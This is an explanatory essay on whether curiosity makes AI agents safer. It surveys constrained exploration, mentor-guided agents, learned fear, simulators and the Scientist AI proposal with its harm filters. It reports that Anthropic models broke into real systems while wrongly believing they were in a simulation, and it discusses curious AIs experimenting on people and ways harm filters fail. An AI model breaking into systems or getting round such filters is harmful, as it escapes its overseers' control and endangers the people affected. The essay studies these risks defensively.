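### Whether curiosity would at least make extinction less likely

Some people online defend a more modest claim, that curiosity would make human extinction less likely, even though a curious AI might still do enormous damage. They argue that an AI that wants to keep learning quickly should seek out complicated systems it cannot yet predict, and perhaps avoid destroying them. Living things fit that description better than rocks, and intelligent ones fit it better still. One supporter concedes that such an AI might want to see what happens when it pokes us, or might not realise we are interesting until it has destroyed us.

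A curious AI is plausibly more likely to preserve people than an AI that cares only about making titanium cubes. The cube-making AI has no reason to keep people once they stop being useful, whereas a curious one might keep some for study. If an AI already cares about people a little, curiosity could give it more reason to spare them, but also more reason to experiment on them.

Even an AI that preserved people because they are interesting might not need to keep many of them. Biologists do not need every fruit fly to study the species, and an AI might learn nearly as much from ten thousand people as from eight billion. If it kept only ten thousand, almost everyone would die, even though humanity would not go extinct.

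## Whether curiosity can make exploration safer

Safe exploration means learning without causing unacceptable or irreversible harm. An AI that cut off a city's water to see how people reacted would learn a lot by doing harm. A self-driving car that hit twenty pedestrians while learning to avoid them did not explore safely, even if it is now an excellent driver.

Researchers usually express this standard as a limit on cost. The designer assigns a cost to each harmful event, such as 1 for every collision, and sets a limit, *d*. The agent then has to solve this problem:

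maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

Safe exploration requires the agent to stay within the limit from its first attempt, when it knows least. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that many algorithms for this problem do not guarantee this.

Curiosity might make exploration safer. People tend to turn away from new things they can't handle and come back once they know more. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for what it could learn would have little reason to rush into situations far beyond its abilities. It would master something simple first, then something slightly harder.

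### Understanding a danger and controlling it

Learning to swim in the shallow end works because shallow water is both easier and less dangerous than deep water, but many other things are easy to learn about and still dangerous to try.

Suppose an agent is learning to run a chemical reaction in a steel vessel surrounded by cooling water. The reaction gives off heat, and its heat output doubles for every 10 degrees that the mixture warms. When the mixture is *T* degrees hotter than the water, the heat flows in kilowatts are:

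heat produced = 0.5 × 2^(*T*/10)

heat removed = *T*/10

At 10 degrees, the reaction produces 1 kilowatt of heat and the water removes 1 kilowatt, so the reaction runs steadily. If the mixture warms to 15 degrees, the water removes slightly more heat than the reaction produces, and the temperature drifts back down. Above 20 degrees, the reaction produces more heat than the water removes. At 30 degrees, it produces 4 kilowatts and the water removes only 3, so the mixture gets hotter and produces heat even faster until the vessel bursts.

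A chemistry student could learn both formulas in an afternoon. An agent that knew them would have high coping potential in Silvia's sense, because it would understand what was happening. But if the vessel had no relief valve and the agent had no way to stop the reaction, it could not prevent the explosion once the mixture was too hot.

Small steps would not solve the problem. If the agent raised the temperature by one degree per run, the step from 20 to 21 degrees would be no harder to learn from than the step from 11 to 12.

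An agent that could predict every detail of the explosion would earn no learning reward for causing it. The danger comes before that point, when the agent knows that the vessel will burst but can still earn a reward by learning how far the pieces fly. People also sometimes knowingly risk an electric shock to get an answer.

The agent's confidence could also be mistaken. Suppose the agent measured the heat produced at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees and fitted a straight line. The line would match every measurement to within 0.06 kilowatts, and it would predict that at higher temperatures the water always removes heat faster than it is produced. At 30 degrees, it would predict about 2.3 kilowatts of heat when the true figure is 4.

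As an agent gains skill, more things seem manageable to it, just as experts are often interested in more complex things than beginners are. A highly capable agent could do the most damage, and if it could understand almost anything, its interest would restrain it the least.

The agent's ability to cope doesn't protect other people either. If the agent runs on a computer in another building, it can survive an explosion that kills the people standing beside the vessel, then start again with a new one.

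Designers could instead reward the agent for staying in control, but in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes that reward produced very little exploration. Where traps were common, agents that sought information kept falling into them.

Whether a curious agent is safer than one that acts at random depends partly on how many actions it takes to cause a disaster. If one wrong action is enough, a random agent will soon take it, while a curious agent might learn to avoid it. If a disaster takes ten particular actions in a row, with three options each time, a random agent has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of causing it on any one attempt. A curious agent that keeps heading for unfamiliar places could cause it much sooner, for the same reason that curiosity rewards help agents find distant goals.

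### Trying everything

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

An "asymptotically optimal" agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, in any environment that a computer program could generate. This standard is lenient in one way, because an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

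Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. They then prove that the agent must repeatedly try everything it keeps getting the chance to try.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 50 times and received nothing. In some possible environment, everything so far would have been identical, but the 51st press would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up on the button would fail in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses.

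If each press of the button has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving endless presses is zero. It can escape destruction only if it permanently loses access to the button and every other means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital where the staff won't let them have a pen.

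The theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually burst the vessel or black out a city unless it lost the ability to do so.

Seeking knowledge does not protect the agent. Two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review explore by seeking information gain, much as Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeker does. Such an agent has a reason to avoid a trap it recognises, but it may have to fall into a trap to recognise it as one.

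The result is less alarming for ordinary curious agents. It gives no estimate of how long the disaster would take, and no real agent needs to succeed in every possible environment. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly, but never tried it and so could never rule out having missed the chance to fly.

An agent can make the same choice. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward, may stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer justifies the loss, and so give up the guarantee of eventually finding the best course of action. The theorem shows that no method of exploring can provide that guarantee while also avoiding every disaster that is still possible. The agent therefore needs some basis other than thorough exploration for deciding what not to try.

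### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' own solution is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn by handing control to the mentor for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to do so. The rest of the time, it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

They prove that Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor falls towards zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The chance falls because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor forever.

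Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave the agent a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

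The mentor chooses actions instead of vetoing Mentee's plans. Cohen and colleagues reason that people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and that they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

Mentee explores safely, but it could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believed the way was clear. It also needs a mentor who can explore without causing harm, and there may be no such person for a reaction that nobody has run. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to parenting, in which adults let children make mistakes they can recover from, such as breaking an arm, but not ones they can't.

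### Cost limits

If the agent has no mentor, a designer can give it a separate limit on harm. Few studies use a curiosity reward and also measure safety violations. The clearest results come from ActSafe, which uses the same estimate of uncertainty to encourage exploration and to limit it.

ActSafe learns a range of plausible models of its environment. In the version for complex tasks, these are several neural networks trained on the same experience. The agent earns a curiosity reward, *σ*, where its predictions are uncertain because it lacks data. It then chooses a plan as follows:

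maximise the expected sum of *σ*, subject to the highest expected cost under any plausible model ≤ *d*

Four of five such models of the reaction vessel might predict that a new setting will keep the mixture below 18 degrees, while the fifth predicts that the vessel will burst. A purely curious agent would be drawn to the setting because the models disagree about it. ActSafe rules it out because a plausible model predicts disaster, and experiments at milder settings instead. If the results disprove the fifth model, the new setting becomes available.

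As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealised version of ActSafe stays within its safety limit in every episode. The proof assumes that similar actions have similar results, that the agent is given a measure of how much each event counts towards the limit, and that it starts with at least one safe way of behaving.

In tests on two simple balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties in ten episodes of learning. A purely curious agent broke the safety limits, as did a version of ActSafe that relied on its best estimate instead of considering every plausible model. ActSafe's caution led it to do somewhat less well at the task afterwards.

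This is direct evidence that a reward for learning is not enough to make exploration safe. The purely curious agent sought uncertainty it could reduce, and it still crossed the safety boundary. However, a pendulum is a very simple system, and the researchers had given ActSafe an exact definition of harm.

The more recent *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) goes further by giving agents no task except to visit as wide a range of situations as possible while obeying explicit constraints. It calls earlier methods of this kind largely heuristic, and enforces the constraints with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Small violations therefore incur only a mild penalty, which would suit a speed limit better than a cliff edge, where even a small violation could be disastrous.

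Agents can also exceed cost limits because they misjudge future costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimation as a key cause of violations during training. For example, suppose ten actions would each cost 5, but the agent's estimates range from 3 to 7. If the limit is 4, the agent will consider an action acceptable only if it has underestimated the cost.

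One method records the regions where the agent has run into trouble and adds a penalty based on an estimate of how often the agent has visited them. This works somewhat like a count-based curiosity reward in reverse. The method significantly reduced violations during training and performed about as well as other methods.

Agents trained with a harm limit of zero can still break it, as He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found in *AutoCost*. They then had a program search for an additional penalty to give the agents. With this penalty, the fully trained agents committed no violations in any of the environments tested, but this does not establish that they caused no harm while learning.

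Too much punishment can also stop an agent from learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain that heavy penalties early in training can make agents avoid anything risky, including the best solutions. They instead gave the agent learned information about how safe its current situation was, which reduced violations during training and improved performance.

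### Learned fear

A person exploring a cave slows down near a drop because they are afraid of falling. Standard curiosity rewards have no counterpart to this fear, so some researchers have tried to add one.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) trains a second network to predict the chance of a catastrophe within the next *k* moves. After each catastrophe, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The network learns to tell them apart, and the agent receives a penalty for entering states that look dangerous, so it can start avoiding a catastrophe before it is about to happen.

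The weakness is that the network learns from catastrophes. An agent can fall off a simulated cliff a thousand times, but causing even one explosion in a chemical plant to train it would be unacceptable.

Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built a fear signal inspired by the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Their agent learned to avoid states that ended the game, even though the game gave it no explicit warning or penalty. When they changed the threshold for triggering fear, the agent showed a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

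The result resembles Erdemli and colleagues' proposal that people become anxious and avoid an answer when they doubt they can handle it. In both cases, avoidance can prevent harm but also learning. For example, someone too anxious to open a letter from the hospital avoids distress today but may miss an urgent appointment.

### Exploring in a simulator

An agent can make mistakes harmlessly in a simulation, but it is hard to build a simulation that responds as the world would, especially to experiments that nobody has tried.

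*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that design experiments and run them in simulated "twins" of real laboratories, where a language model produces the results. To check the model's accuracy, the researchers replayed 63 requests whose real results were on record. When the model had only a description of the task, 41% of its answers deviated from the record. This fell to 14% when it also had the raw materials from the laboratory, and to 2% with the full TwinLab system.

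The simulated experiments also seem to have been useful. The researchers tested two models on 33 tasks in which the agents lacked the decisive data, refusing every request for an experiment, and neither model solved any. With experiments allowed, one of those models solved 6, and at least one of the agents tested solved 28.

The 2% figure is impressive, but it applies only to experiments that people had already carried out, and a curious agent would be most interested in experiments nobody has tried. If nobody has heated the mixture above 20 degrees, there is no record of the vessel bursting, and the simulation might wrongly predict that heating it further is safe. An agent that trusted this prediction could then do real damage.

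The agent may also be wrong to think it is in a simulation, as Anthropic's models were when they broke into real systems.

### Learning what people would object to

All these limits depend on someone deciding what counts as harm. Few people would think to list every flask that a laboratory cleaning robot must not throw away. Designers could instead leave the agent uncertain about what people want and give it a reason to find out.

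Suppose the robot finds an unlabelled flask that is 90% likely to be rubbish. It gains 1 point for throwing the flask away if it is rubbish, loses 50 if it is someone's sample, and loses 0.1 for asking. On average, the robot would lose 4.1 points by throwing the flask away, gain nothing by leaving it, and gain 0.8 by asking and then doing what the owner wants, so it should ask.

A curiosity reward could help the robot decide which questions to ask. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the agent learns what counts as harmful from an evaluator's feedback and uses novelty to choose which behaviour to ask about. This saves the evaluator from judging the same behaviour repeatedly. But feedback on something the agent has already done comes too late to prevent harm, unless the agent did it in a simulation.

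Agents can also learn from watching experts. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes an agent that infers unstated safety rules from demonstrations. In one task, the agent's safety costs were 92% lower than those of an agent trained without constraints. In another, they were 76% lower, but its task reward was slightly below zero, so it was safer partly because it failed at the task.

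An agent that is curious about people's wishes may still act against them. A robot rewarded only for learning what people object to could throw away flasks and watch who got upset. The robot in the example above asks because it loses points for destroying a sample, a reason it wouldn't have if it valued only knowledge. It also stops asking once it is certain, even if it is wrong.

### Separating understanding from acting

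One could avoid many of these problems by building an AI that works out which experiments would be informative but can't carry them out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

They argue that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only output would be probabilities. One part of it would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

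To choose an experiment, the system would consider many theories that fit the data and predict the result under each. It would favour the experiments expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. The system, or a second copy of it, would also estimate each experiment's chance of causing harm and reject those above a set limit. People would then perform or simulate the chosen experiment and give the system the results.

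In effect, this uses information gain to rank suggestions rather than to reward actions. If the most informative experiment were to heat the vessel to 25 degrees, a chemist could run it in a tiny vessel behind a blast shield, or choose not to run it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals. One important condition is that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. An agent trained with a curiosity reward would violate that condition, because its reward depends on what it observes after acting.

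The argument depends on assumptions about training, and it does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues more generally that a separate filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI.

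No full-scale version of Scientist AI exists to test. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing the system, announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia that would help it train and evaluate core components at scale.

The best experimental evidence so far comes from a much simpler test of the harm filter. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high. An agent makes up to 25 pulls while learning how much each lever pays, and the filter blocks any lever whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit.

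One version of the filter blocks levers based on the most pessimistic theory that is still credible. When the researchers counted many theories as credible, the filter blocked almost every lever, and the agent rarely died but won little. With very few credible theories, it blocked almost nothing and the agent often died.

Even a filter that used the true risks allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would have a 93% chance of dying. A limit that seems strict for one experiment can therefore be very lax for a curious agent that plans to run thousands.

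### Finding hazards early

Curiosity can make an agent safer when the agent also has a separate limit on harm. An agent that knows only a few safe ways of behaving may need to learn about others before it can do its job. If it pursues only the task reward, it may never collect the evidence needed to tell that they are safe.

As and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in three tasks that gave no reward until the robot succeeded. ActSafe did much better than an otherwise similar agent that sought only the task reward, and it broke the safety limit only once. Its curiosity had given it a better model of what would happen, which it could use to find the goal and avoid harm.

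These robots first had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which they could break the limits without penalty. This period supplied less than 5% of all the data they collected, but As and colleagues consider some preparation of this kind necessary because an untrained network cannot predict what is dangerous. A developer could use such a period to let a curious agent look for hazards in a closed test area before anyone relied on it. The agent might then find hazards where they do little damage, whereas a less curious agent would first meet them in use.

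However, containing an experiment can change its result. Suppose the chemist runs the reaction safely in a small vessel and then builds one of the same shape but ten times as wide. It holds 1,000 times as much of the mixture but has only 100 times the surface, so the water removes only a tenth as much heat from each litre. A reaction that ran steadily in the small vessel would overheat from the start in the large one. A curious agent that had tried small vessels of several sizes might have noticed the pattern and warned the chemist before anyone built the large one.
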